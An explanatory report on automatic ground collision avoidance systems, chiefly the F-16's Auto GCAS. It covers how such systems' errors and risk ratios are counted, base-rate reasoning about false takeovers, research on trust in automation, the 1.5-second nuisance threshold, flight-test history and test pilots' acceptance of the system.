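# Pilot acceptance of automatic collision avoidance and the reliability it requires

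## What automatic collision avoidance does and how its errors are counted

An automatic collision avoidance system detects an imminent collision, flies the escape manoeuvre without input from the pilot, and then returns control. The best known is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which steers an aircraft away from terrain. US F-16 and F-35 fighters carry it, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* (2024), an event notice from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Safety Team. Other systems are designed to avoid collisions with other aircraft, and engineers have flown an experimental ground collision avoidance system on a light aeroplane.

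Auto GCAS is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain (CFIT), in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, unaware of the danger or too slow to escape it. These accidents kill both fighter pilots and private pilots. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) calls the CFIT rate among light aircraft unacceptably high, even for those with warning equipment. The FAA-sponsored report sets out how an automatic system for light aircraft could win approval.

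The pilot of a crewed aircraft is already responsible for avoiding the ground, and a system that overrides the pilot can go wrong in two ways. It can fail to prevent a crash or even cause one. It can also interrupt pilots so often that they switch it off and lose its protection.

### From warnings to takeovers

Earlier equipment warned pilots but left them to fly the escape. A terrain awareness and warning system compares the aircraft's position and path with a stored map of the ground and sounds an alarm if the aircraft is about to hit it. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain why warnings were not enough. Some pilots cannot respond to an alarm because a hard turn has drained the blood from their brains and left them unconscious. Others are disoriented, and if they respond by pulling back on the stick while upside down,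 they hit the ground sooner. Even a pilot who is awake and oriented may misread a warning or fly the wrong escape, and false warnings are common enough that pilots learn to discount them. LeClair and colleagues add that some pilots do not take in the warning because they are fixed on one task or have too many.

A warning also has to come early, because the pilot needs time to react. FAA guidance on airliner traffic alerts, as LeClair and colleagues report it, assumes five seconds. US Air Force flight testers, who plan dives towards the ground as part of their work, class any test that leaves less than 2.5 seconds to react as high risk, and below 1.5 seconds they require a well-tested automatic recovery system. If a designer adds several seconds of human reaction to the front of every alarm, many alarms will sound while a competent pilot still has the hill in view and a turn in mind. A system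 that flies the manoeuvre itself needs no such allowance and can wait. So taking control, which looks like the more intrusive design, may well interrupt pilots less often than warning them does. (Test pilots measured on the F-16 how late a takeover has to come before they stop minding it.)

LeClair and colleagues describe how automatic collision avoidance works in a light aircraft. The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and, in some designs, several escape routes. It waits until the last route that clears the terrain is about to be lost, then alerts the pilot, engages the autopilot and flies the escape. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, the system either returns control to the pilot or leaves the autopilot flying, depending on the design. The pilot must be able to disconnect it at any point and fly by hand, since the takeover might be a mistake.

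The more of a task automation takes over, from noticing a danger to choosing a response, the more it helps when it is right and the more it hurts when it fails, especially the first time. Human-factors researchers compare this to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is, and slides that NASA publishes call the comparison the lumberjack analogy. A false takeover moves the aircraft, whereas a false warning takes some of the pilot's attention.

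### Four kinds of error

The engineers who developed Auto GCAS followed three rules, which Lyons and colleagues list in order of priority as "do no harm", "do not impede" and "avoid collision". Avoiding collisions is the system's purpose, but it ranks last. An aircraft that never needs saving should be no worse off for carrying the system, and its pilot should hardly notice it.

A nuisance activation is a takeover that the pilot judges unnecessary or too early, even though the system is working as designed. For example, the system might pull up while a pilot is flying through a valley in clear weather and planning to turn two seconds later. An erroneous activation comes from a fault, such as a bad sensor reading, a wrong prediction of the aircraft's path, or a terrain database that makes the aircraft climb to avoid a hill that isn't there. The two can feel much the same to the pilot, and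 LeClair and colleagues separate them by consequence as well as by cause. If a takeover could become dangerous unless the pilot steps in promptly, they do not count it as a nuisance, even if the equipment is working well. Pilots can also be wrong about whether a takeover was needed, and one who never saw the hill may well report a rescue as a nuisance.

A failed recovery occurs when the system does not avoid a real threat because it acts too late, inadequately or not at all. It might, for example, begin pulling an aircraft out of a steep dive one second too late. An induced collision is one that the system causes when there was otherwise no danger. For example, a database error could trigger an escape turn in an aircraft that is in cloud and about to pass well clear of a ridge, and the turn could take it into the next mountain.

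Induced collisions result from erroneous activations, but most erroneous activations should not cause a collision. LeClair and colleagues reason that in daylight and clear air, a properly alerted pilot will probably see that nothing is ahead and intervene correctly, even at fairly low altitude. In cloud, pilots have to check other instruments to decide whether to trust the system, and the safety margin shrinks while they do. The same fault is therefore much more serious on some flights than on others, which makes it hard to assign it a single severity.

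### The risk ratio

To find out whether a system does more good than harm overall, LeClair and colleagues borrow a measure from the traffic collision avoidance systems on airliners:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\text{risk of collision with the system}}{\text{risk of collision without it}}$$

(The sentence introducing this formula in their roadmap inverts the fraction, but the equation and their interpretation of its values are correct.) A ratio near zero means the system removes almost all collisions. A ratio of one means it makes no difference, and a ratio above one means the aircraft would be safer without it.

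The top of the fraction has several parts. Some collisions lie outside what the system is for. A design may, for instance, lock the system out when the landing gear is down, since an aircraft with its gear down is usually supposed to be approaching the ground. Call these $N$. To them add the failed recoveries, $U$, and the induced collisions, $I$. If $W$ is the number of collisions that would happen without the system, then

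$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{N + U + I}{W}$$

Suppose a fleet would have 100 collisions without the system. With it, the fleet has five that the system could never have prevented, two from failed recoveries and one induced by the system, so the ratio is 8/100, or 0.08. The ratio would stay below one even if the system caused dozens of collisions, as long as it prevented more than it caused.

LeClair and colleagues would permit a much lower probability of induced collisions than of failed recoveries. When a recovery fails, the aircraft was about to crash anyway, but an induced collision kills people who were in no danger, which they call "a completely different situation philosophically." They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as evidence that showing how many collisions a safety system prevents is not enough. However, they see little point in paying for a system that never causes harm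 but seldom saves anyone, which would have a ratio just below one.

Nuisance activations appear nowhere in the formula, because a needless climb that ends safely is not a collision. They come in through the off switch. If pilots fly a share $q$ of their hours with the system off, and those hours are as dangerous as the rest, then

$$\text{fleet-wide risk ratio} = q + (1 - q) \times \text{risk ratio}$$

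With the ratio of 0.08 above and the system off for 40% of the time, the result is about 0.45. The fleet then has about 45 collisions instead of eight, even though no component has failed. LeClair and colleagues report that operators of light aircraft often ignore or disable collision warning systems that are prone to nuisance warnings, and they conclude that an automatic system for those aircraft must have a lower nuisance rate than the warning systems.

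### How often a takeover is justified

A pilot who feels the aircraft pull up on its own may wonder how likely it is that there was anything to avoid. The answer depends mostly on how rare real threats are. Let $b$ be the rate of real threats per flight hour, meaning occasions on which the aircraft would otherwise hit something. Let $s$ be the share of those that the system detects, and $f$ the rate of unneeded activations per flight hour, nuisance and erroneous together. Over $H$ hours the system makes $s \cdot b \cdot H$ justified takeovers and $f \cdot H$ unneeded ones. The hours cancel, and the chance that any given takeover is justified comes out as

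$$\frac{s \cdot b}{s \cdot b + f}$$

Suppose a real threat arises once every 100,000 flight hours and the system detects 98.5% of such threats. That detection rate is in line with the protection rate in a 2025 FAA-sponsored evaluation of a ground collision avoidance system for light aircraft.

| Unneeded activations | Chance that a takeover is justified |
|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 hours | about 1% |
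| 1 per 10,000 hours | about 9% |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | about 50% |
| 1 per 1,000,000 hours | about 91% |

Better detection barely changes these numbers. With one unneeded activation per 100,000 hours, raising $s$ from 0.985 to 1 increases the chance that an activation is needed from 49.6% to only 50%. Nearly all the improvement has to come from lowering $f$. At one unneeded takeover per thousand hours, a pilot who flies 3,000 hours in a career can expect about three unneeded takeovers and has roughly a 3% chance of ever being saved.

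The table gives averages, but $b$ varies enormously with the kind of flying. Real threats are far more common at night, low among mountains, than in cruise over a plain, so the same equipment could be mostly right in the mountains and mostly wrong over the plain. Pilots also often know things that the average leaves out. A pilot who can see that the air ahead is clear has good reason to doubt a takeover, while one who has just lost sight of the horizon should probably trust it even if most takeovers are needless.

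The calculation is an application of Bayes' theorem that came to aviation from the study of alarms. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, examined the problem in cars, where practical limits on sensors make perfect detection hard. Because crashes are rare, even a good sensor then produces mostly false alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a "fail-safe approach" common in safety-related work, in which designers set the alarm threshold very low to miss as little as possible, and most of the alarms are false as a result. People then respond more slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

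### Trust, misuse and disuse

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that something will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed by it. Reliance is behaviour, and people don't always rely on what they trust. A pilot might trust a system but leave it off because there is no time to engage it. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust tends to lead to misuse, and too little leads to disuse. As examples of misuse, Lee and See describe pilots who trusted an autopilot and did not intervene as it flew their Airbus A320 into a crash, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. As an example of disuse, operators at some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost any benefit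 they offered.

The terms misuse and disuse come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who used misuse for over-reliance on automation and disuse for neglect of it. They blamed disuse mostly on false alarms, which often arise because designers ignore how rare the condition is when they balance false alarms against misses. They used a third term, abuse, for when managers and designers automate a function without considering the effect on the people who work with it.

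Both failures threaten Auto GCAS. A pilot who distrusts it can turn it off. Lyons and colleagues fear that a pilot who trusts it too much may fly more aggressively, believing it will always step in, and treat an emergency system as a combat tool. Auto GCAS's designers assumed that pilots would fly exactly as before. If pilots take more risks, $b$ goes up, and so does the number of collisions the system cannot prevent.

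### What false alarms and misses do to people

Most of the experimental evidence concerns aids that warn. Researchers distinguish compliance, acting when the aid signals a problem, from reliance, continuing with other work when the aid is silent. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. If an aid never misses a problem, its silence always means there is none, however many false alarms it gives.

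Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested 32 students on two simultaneous tasks. Each kept a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range. After practice, they completed 80 trials of 30 seconds each, and the gauge went out of range in half of them. One group worked without help. The others had a voice alert that was either perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses, and the experimenters told them which kind of error to expect.

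| Aid | Real failures signalled | False alarms | Mean time to respond to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0.42 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 | 1.91 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 | 0.88 s |

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid did worse than students with no aid, even though it had caught every failure. They responded late because they checked the gauge before believing the voice. They also steered worse than the group with the perfect aid while the voice was silent, so false alarms had damaged their reliance as well as their compliance. Misses hurt only reliance, and students responded to the miss-prone aid's alerts as fast as to the perfect aid's.

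An earlier experiment gives weaker support for the same conclusion. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked the eyes of people flying simulated drones. Misses drew their gaze away from the ground they were supposed to be searching, and false alarms delayed their response to alerts, as the theory of two separate effects predicts. Dixon and colleagues report that, in the same data, false alarms also drew attention towards the instruments during quiet periods, but the experiment was too small to be conclusive.

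In the 2006 experiment, 40 of the 72 alarms from the false-alarm-prone aid were true, or 56%. That is a little better than the 50% that a collision avoidance system achieves in the illustration above with one unneeded takeover per 100,000 hours. The comparison is imperfect because the students met a false alarm about every 75 seconds and could learn the rate, while a pilot may experience one takeover in years and must form an opinion from that and from what colleagues say. Compliance and reliance also involve different choices when the system flies the aircraft. Compliance roughly means leaving the controls alone during the manoeuvre, which an unconscious pilot does by default, and reliance is largely a matter of leaving the system switched on. If false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance, as Dixon and colleagues found, needless takeovers may make pilots less willing to leave the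 system on, which is the one decision every pilot still makes before an emergency.

False alarms may not always be the worse error. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of alerts on a cockpit traffic display, found that missed conflicts harmed performance, while a system with four false alarms for every miss improved it. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites an experiment in which misses and false alarms that were equally easy to spot did similar damage to trust. Its argument about trains applies fairly well to aircraft. A false alarm means some needless braking, but a miss may mean a death, and people who have those consequences in mind could rank the errors differently from students doing a joystick task. That would favour a system that intervenes somewhat too often, if pilots think about the crash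 it might prevent. However, Dixon and colleagues suspected that people react more to how noticeable an error is than to how much it matters, and a takeover is very noticeable.

### The 70% threshold

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon proposed the rule of thumb that an automated aid less than about 70% reliable is worse than none. Reliability here means the share of cases in which the aid was right, whether it gave an alarm or stayed silent. They collected 16 studies with 35 comparisons between aided and unaided performance and scored each comparison by whether the aid had significantly helped or hurt. A line fitted through the scores crossed from harm to benefit at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77.

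Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, redid the analysis for the FAA with stricter methods. They dropped studies that lacked a proper unaided comparison, added three, and replaced the scores with the measured size of each effect. Their crossing point, 0.65, is close to the original, but the interval around it runs from 0.39 to 0.72. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in how much the aids helped. Only two of their 12 studies showed any harm from automation, and both came from the same research group and used very similar tasks. Without those two, there is no crossing point. The result supports the idea that more reliable aids help more, but gives very little support to any particular number. The 70% figure is still in use, and *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a 2025 paper, gives a critical range of 70–75%.

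*Transparent systems, opaque results*, also from 2025, summarises research in which people rely more on automation as it improves, but by less than the improvement warrants. People might therefore still underuse a system that had passed a reliability threshold.

Reliability is not a useful measure for collision avoidance, because real threats are so rare that correct silences far outnumber every other outcome. If each flight hour counts as one decision and a threat arises once in 100,000 hours, a system that never acts is 99.999% reliable. Rein and colleagues found a milder form of this problem with Conflict Probe, FAA software that predicts for air traffic controllers when two aircraft will come too close. It easily passed the threshold when they counted its correct silences generously, and it failed when they left them out. The share of alarms that are true would be a more natural measure,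 and it is the one the base-rate formula gives. But across the studies Rein and colleagues collected, that share had no statistically significant relationship with how much the aid helped, so they could not set a cutoff for it. This literature does not show how rare unneeded takeovers have to be before pilots will accept them.

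## The F-16 ground system: how late a takeover must come

The engineers who developed Auto GCAS for the F-16 set out to measure in flight how late a takeover must come. If the autopilot takes over only after an alert pilot would already have pulled up, few takeovers should seem unnecessary.

Ground warnings had shown that pilots stop heeding a system that acts too early. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, reported that controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) was still the leading cause of aircraft loss in the US Air Force after a decade of work on the problem, and they blamed mainly nuisance warnings. Pilots quickly learned to "tune out" the warnings or switched the equipment off. Suplisson (2015), in *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)*, cites a Pentagon safety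 council's finding that the CFIT rate among US fighters had shown no statistically significant change in 40 years, despite training and warning equipment.

The US Navy had more success with warnings. Its safety centre credited the terrain warning system on the F/A-18 with a statistically significant fall in CFIT. The F/A-18 office later declined to pay for an automatic version because the newest model, the Super Hornet, had gone without a CFIT accident since 2004. That model also had better displays and protection against spins, so the warnings may not be the only reason for its record.

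### A safety aid for bombing tests

In 1984 the Air Force was testing an F-16 that dropped bombs automatically from 200 feet while pulling 5 g, which makes a pilot feel five times as heavy as usual. Engineers added an automatic pull-up to protect the crew if the bombing system went wrong, and Auto GCAS grew out of that work. The first version worked only over flat ground. For a second round of 118 flights, from 1991 to 1993, they added a digital terrain map so that the system could also avoid hills. According to the test report, which Suplisson quotes, automation allowed the pull-up to start later, which helped to prevent needless pull-ups.

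In 1995 an undetected failure caused the bombing system to start a 5-g barrel roll towards the ground from 500 feet. Auto GCAS took over at 420 feet, with the aircraft banked past the vertical, and the aircraft bottomed out at 290 feet. The pilot reacted half a second after the system did. Test engineers later calculated that with this delay the aircraft would have lost another 475 feet, putting it 185 feet underground.

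By 1996 the Air Force had run out of money for the work, and the team looked abroad for partners and found Sweden. Swedish pilots routinely flew at 100 feet over mountainous country and crashed into terrain at about twice the American rate, according to *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an *Aviation Week* writer's account of a flight in the test aircraft. Swihart, Barfield and colleagues (1998), in *Results of a Joint US/Swedish Auto Ground Collision Avoidance System Program*, list the partners as the Air Force's research laboratory and flight test centre, NASA, Lockheed Martin, the Swedish defence procurement agency and Saab. The partners had the F-16 and Saab's JAS 39 Gripen in mind.

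### Measuring a nuisance

From January to October 1997, test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California flew an F-16 towards the ground under different conditions, waiting as long as they felt comfortable before triggering a recovery. The autopilot then rolled the wings level and pulled up at 5 g. Suplisson explains that the team used the autopilot so that every recovery would be the same whoever was flying. If a run had felt comfortable, the pilot set up the same dive again and triggered the recovery at a lower altitude.

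After each run the pilot rated their anxiety. Niedober, Ho and colleagues explain in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (2011) that these ratings showed whether a pilot had accidentally started the recovery sooner or later than intended. Without them, a pilot who misjudged a dive and pulled up in alarm would have looked the same as one who was comfortable going that low.

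The engineers timed each recovery by Time Available, the number of seconds left before the planned recovery could no longer clear the ground. They found that a takeover with more than 1.5 seconds left would annoy an alert pilot. A takeover that starts after Time Available reaches zero is too late. A good takeover has to begin within the last 1.5 seconds, a window called the nuisance budget.

The pilots in these tests knew exactly what lay ahead. Niedober and colleagues found that pilots add a safety buffer when they are unsure of the situation, for example in turbulence or poor visibility. Most pilots on most flights would therefore probably pull up earlier than the test pilots did, which makes 1.5 seconds a fairly strict limit. However, the tests measured only one escape maneuver, a roll to wings level and a pull-up. Suplisson points out that a takeover interferes if an aware pilot has time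 to escape along another path. A pilot who plans to turn past a hill can often wait longer than one who has to climb over it, and might object to a pull-up even with less than 1.5 seconds left.

### Why time replaced height

Earlier work on nuisance warnings had used height above the ground as its measure. Some simple mechanics shows why height does not work. Take an aircraft that is diving with its wings level at speed $V$ and angle $\gamma$ below the horizon. It pulls $n$ times the force of gravity, and its speed stays constant. The pull bends its path upwards at a rate of $g(n-\cos\gamma)/V$, because gravity takes back part of the pull, while the aircraft sinks at $V\sin\gamma$. Adding up the sink until the path is level gives the height it loses:

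$$h = \frac{V^2}{g}\,\ln\frac{n-\cos\gamma}{n-1}$$

At 250 metres per second, or about 490 knots, a 5-g pull-out from a 30-degree dive loses about 210 m. The aircraft is sinking at 125 metres per second, so a margin of 1.5 seconds adds about 190 m. An alert pilot would therefore call any takeover above about 400 m a nuisance, and no takeover below 210 m can succeed. The same sum for other dives at the same speed gives very different heights:

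| Dive angle | Height lost in a 5-g pull-out | Height lost in 1.5 seconds | Highest acceptable takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 25 m | 65 m | 90 m |
| 30° | 210 m | 190 m | 400 m |
| 60° | 750 m | 325 m | 1,075 m |

An aircraft 400 m up has almost nine seconds to spare in the 10-degree dive and 1.5 seconds in the 30-degree dive. In the 60-degree dive, it is already too late to recover. A takeover at a fixed height would therefore come much too early in the shallowest dive or much too late in the steepest. Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, gives this as the reason for measuring in seconds. The time left to react takes account of speed, dive angle and what the aircraft can do.

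The calculation leaves out the roll and the time the pull takes to build up. In the 1998 test aircraft, the autopilot rolled at 180 degrees a second and increased the pull by about 4 g a second. In the 30-degree dive, the aircraft loses roughly another 60 m while the pull builds up. An aircraft that starts upside down loses at least 60 m more, because the autopilot doesn't begin the pull until the bank angle is below 90 degrees.

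Sources differ on what the 1.5-second figure measures. Suplisson, and Niedober and colleagues, count it back from the last moment when a full recovery still works, the only version here that agrees with how the pilots flew the 1997 tests. According to *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, pilots typically pulled up about 1.5 seconds before they would hit the ground. In the example's 30-degree dive that would be at 190 m, which is 20 m too low for a 5-g pull-out to work. Aviation Today reports a version from Billie Flynn, a Lockheed Martin test pilot, in which 1.5 seconds is the last point at which an aware pilot could prevent a crash. But the pilots in the tests recovered when they stopped being comfortable, and they could have waited about 1.5 seconds longer and survived. Lyons and colleagues omit the figure and set the limit at the moment when the recovery just misses the ground, which would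 leave the designers no margin.

### Aggressive and timely

Niedober and colleagues summarize the nuisance test results as two requirements. A takeover must be aggressive, using a large part of the manoeuvring ability the aircraft has at that moment. It must also be timely, starting late enough not to be a nuisance but early enough to clear the ground.

Suplisson points out that a gentle recovery can strike an alert pilot as a nuisance even if it starts as late as possible. If the designers had chosen a gentler 3-g pull, recovering from the same 30-degree dive would take about 413 m of altitude, so the takeover would have to begin about 1.6 seconds before the last moment for a 5-g pull. A pilot who knows the aircraft can pull 5 g would see even the latest possible 3-g takeover as slightly too early. An aggressive takeover can also be a nuisance if it starts five seconds before it needs to.

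Suplisson turned the two requirements into mathematics in order to design recoveries for large military aircraft. In that version, a recovery is aggressive if at least one control, such as the pull or the bank angle, stays at its permitted limit until the aircraft reaches its closest point to the ground. It is timely if the distance at that point exactly equals a chosen buffer:

$$\min_t \lVert X_{\text{aircraft}}(t) - X_{\text{terrain}} \rVert = d_{\text{buffer}}$$

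A larger minimum distance means that the system could have waited, and a smaller one means that it waited too long.

It is less clear whether 1.5 seconds holds for other aircraft. Niedober and colleagues argue that it does, because differences in performance already enter through the aggressive part of the rule. A transport aircraft needs far longer to pull out than a fighter, but on their account its pilot should want the same margin on top. Suplisson says that nobody knows the nuisance boundary for any large military aircraft and that each type would need its own flight tests. Suplisson's position looks safer. The 1997 results came from fighter pilots in a fighter, and a margin of comfort could well depend on how familiar a pilot is with hard manoeuvres near the ground. (Light aircraft, which cannot pull nearly as hard, needed gentler manoeuvres.)

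### A takeover step by step

Auto GCAS first locates the aircraft by combining satellite navigation with inertial sensors that track its movements. A monitor puts the system on standby if the quality of this information falls outside tolerance. The main sensors do not transmit, because a radar sweeping the ground ahead could reveal the aircraft to an enemy.

The software then looks up the terrain in a stored map, which holds a height for points about 90 m apart. It selects only the area the aircraft could reach from its current manoeuvre and divides it into bands by distance. It puts the highest point in each band into a two-dimensional profile of the ground ahead, which is much quicker to check than the full terrain.

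Twelve times a second, the software predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now. The predicted path includes a short delay while the system responds, then the roll to wings level, the 5-g pull and the climb that follows. The software also accounts for the aircraft's weight, the stores it is carrying and the thrust available. At low speed, when the wings cannot produce 5 g, it assumes the strongest pull they can produce, down to 2 g. The autopilot starts the recovery when the predicted path touches the terrain profile plus a safety buffer.

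If the bank angle is 90 degrees or less, the autopilot starts the roll and the pull together. If the angle is more than 90 degrees, it has to roll first, because pulling would drive the aircraft toward the ground. The 1998 test aircraft also pushed its nose away from the ground while inverted, which threw the pilot up against the straps. The test director warned that pilots would bang their heads on the canopy, but thought this acceptable in a system meant only to save lives. Once the aircraft was on a path clear of the terrain, the autopilot returned control and a voice announced "You got it!"

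Every step contains some error, so the team started the recovery slightly early. Niedober and colleagues report that the 1.5 seconds became the allowance for all these errors together. That is worth 190 m of height in the 30-degree dive but only 65 m in the 10-degree dive. The older US military terrain maps contained errors of hundreds of feet in places, and sometimes more than a thousand, so one bad patch could use up the whole allowance. The F-16 programme chose a map that a space shuttle crew made by radar in February 2000, using one method over about ten days. That map often records the tops of trees and buildings instead of the bare ground, which suits a system for avoiding them. Its first release had gaps and false spikes, so engineers had to wait for a corrected one.

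Two chevrons on the head-up display, which projects flight information in front of the pilot's eyes, show that a takeover is approaching. In the 1998 tests they appeared about five seconds before the recovery and moved towards each other, and the recovery began when their points met. Unlike a warning, they do not require the pilot to act. Test pilots told Lyons and colleagues that the chevrons helped them anticipate the system, but Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots could also use them to judge how close to the ground they can fly.

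On Saab's Gripen, by contrast, pilots get arrows and a spoken "pull up" about 1.5 to 2.5 seconds before the takeover and are expected to fly the escape themselves, according to Suplisson. The system takes over only if they don't. If Gripen takeovers also begin within the last 1.5 seconds, these warnings always come while pilots would still mind an interruption. In an F-16, separate equipment gives the warnings.

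Pilots insisted on having the final say, so the first design let them override the autopilot at any time during a recovery. Tests then showed that a 0.3-second override could lose hundreds of feet of altitude, even if the pilot was only slightly wrong. The 1998 version therefore blocked the pilot from rolling or yawing the aircraft during a recovery, so that a confused pilot could not spoil it by steering. The pilot could still pull harder, up to the limits of the wing, or cancel the takeover completely with a paddle switch on the stick or a push of 19 pounds.

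### Why avoiding the collision comes last

*Point of Recovery*, Shapiro's article in the Air Force's own magazine, details the designers' three rules. First, the system must do no harm, which means it must not cause a loss of controlled flight, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or endanger either. Second, it must not impede the pilot, so it must stay in the background while the pilot flies low, attacks ground targets, fights other aircraft or flies in close formation. Third, it must avoid collisions.

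Suplisson explains that the goals are in this order because the third depends on the other two. A pull-up that could make matters worse can't count as protection, and pilots will switch off a system that interferes with their mission. Suppose a design that takes over early prevents 99% of the crashes it is meant for, and one that takes over later prevents 98%. If pilots switch off the early design for a tenth of their flying time but always leave the later one on, about 11 of every 100 such crashes will still happen with the early design, compared with two with the later one.

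This ranking can't be strict, since a system that never did anything would satisfy the first two rules perfectly, but it is a guide for when the rules conflict. If the navigation data degrade, the system goes to standby and leaves the pilot unprotected, because a false pull-up would be worse. The 1998 version also went to standby when the pilot lowered the landing gear or opened the refuelling door. The designers likewise put avoiding nuisance ahead of protection when they barred the recovery from starting more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment. An earlier start would save a few pilots whose recoveries turn out worse than the software predicted. Whether the limit is justified depends on how many pilots would switch off a system that acted earlier, and the flight tests measured discomfort, which is only a rough guide to that.

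### What the test flights showed

The joint team flew the complete system in 1998, making 29 flights and more than 350 test manoeuvres, according to *Ground Collision Avoidance System*. On the writer's flight, the test pilot re-enacted several fatal accidents. In one, the pilot let the nose drop out of a hard turn, as if unconscious, until the aircraft was pointing 55 degrees down. The autopilot recovered it 280 feet above an artificial floor that the team had set at 6,000 feet. The pilot also flew a low-level route at about 200 feet and more than 500 knots, over ridges and through gaps in the hills, without a needless takeover. Dives at a mountainside were harder to test at realistic heights, because none of the programme's pilots would let the system wait until the aircraft was predicted to come within 100 feet of the slope.

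Funding then ran out again. It returned after Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld ordered the armed forces in 2003 to halve their accidents. According to a 2006 Pentagon business case, fighters could not reach the accident targets without automatic systems. A new programme began in 2007 and put the system on a production F-16. In a 2009 briefing, Skoog counted seven preventable crashes and five deaths since the project started.

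Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010) announced the end of development testing after the 103rd flight, which ranged from Edwards to Death Valley and the Sierra Nevada. A Lockheed engineer aboard saw dirt kicked up from the desert floor and no needless takeovers. Suplisson gives the programme's totals as 141 flight hours and 1,670 automatic recoveries, or about one recovery every five minutes. Shapiro reports that the recoveries took place "without a single failure".

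The run of 1,670 successes is good evidence that the autopilot could fly the recovery reliably from many starting points. Such a run would have been nearly impossible if the true failure rate had been one in 100. It is still statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in 560, assuming the tests resembled real emergencies.

Skoog says that the test team simulated every run before flying it and began with at least four seconds of reaction time to spare. The crews then worked down to three seconds, two and finally 1.5 on the runs that replayed accidents over smooth terrain, but never below 1.5. Engineers on the ground monitored the aircraft's height, dive and speed and could call off a run. These precautions were sensible, but they meant that the replays tested recoveries with height in reserve, whereas a real recovery may use up nearly all of its 1.5 seconds.

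The flights provide much less evidence about needless takeovers. Suplisson describes the system as nuisance-free, and the low-level flying was a demanding test of that. But even if there were no needless takeovers in the 141 hours, the true rate could be as high as one every 47 hours. In the illustration in Section 1, one needless takeover per thousand hours was enough to make about 99% of takeovers needless. A few hundred hours of testing isn't enough to distinguish such a system from a very good one. Rare sensor or software faults could also stay hidden for thousands of hours.

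The other well-known figure is 98%, and people have stated it more firmly as they have repeated it. Lyons and colleagues say that the team designed Auto GCAS to prevent up to 98% of historical incidents. According to Suplisson, the team sorted all F-16 CFIT accidents into nine categories, flew 48 test flights across them and judged that the system would have saved the pilot and the aircraft in 98% of the accidents. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology (ACAT)*, a fact sheet from AFRL, the laboratory that ran the programme, says simply that the system "can prevent" 98%.

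Replaying past accidents is a sensible test because the team could not pick easy cases. In the replays, the recovery was fast enough for nearly all the ways F-16 pilots had flown into the ground. Failed recoveries would account for the remaining 2%. The estimate leaves out collisions that the system itself might cause, because the accidents happened before the system existed. It also assumes that the system is switched on and working.

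The Pentagon's 2006 business case used the same kind of reasoning. It applied past accident rates to the fleet's expected future flying and estimated that the system would save 11 pilots and 17 F-16s between 2011 and 2025. That estimate would be too high if pilots often switched the system off, and past accident rates would be a poor guide if the system led them to fly closer to the ground. The Air Force began to learn whether pilots did either when it fitted Auto GCAS to its operational F-16s in late 2014.

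## F-16 pilots after the system entered service

Auto GCAS met "fierce resistance" from many F-16 pilots, according to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from the Australian Society of Air Safety Investigators. Joseph Lyons, a psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, recalls in Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust* that pilots initially "did not really like" a technology that takes full control of their aircraft. Koltai, Ho and colleagues report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that some people in the Air Force believed controlled flight into terrain "weeds out the weak". On that view, good pilots don't crash and don't need the system. Combat equipment also tended to win funding ahead of safety equipment, so the programme's supporters presented Auto GCAS as both.

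The Air Force paid for two studies of pilots' trust in the system, one of the test pilots who had helped develop it and one of the operational pilots who then had to fly with it.

### Interviews with 15 test pilots

Nhut Ho, an engineering professor at California State University, Northridge, led the first study from 2012 to 2014, as Lachance (2015) reports in *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems*. The 15 test pilots, 14 men and one woman, were 28 to 65 years old. All had flown Auto GCAS at least once, and they had worked with it for a median of 2.5 years. Because the pilots were too busy for the planned two-hour interviews, each filled in an online questionnaire and then sat for an interview of 20 to 60 minutes. The team transcribed the recordings and looked for recurring themes without starting from a hypothesis. They also watched test missions and joined the pilots at conferences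 and meals.

From the interviews, Lyons and colleagues identify four reasons pilots trusted the system. The main one was that it avoided false alarms. Pilots said it did not act sooner than they would have, which was the aim of the 1.5-second nuisance threshold. They also trusted it because they had seen it work reliably in testing, because the chevrons let them anticipate a takeover, and because the escape manoeuvre was close to what they had been trained to do.

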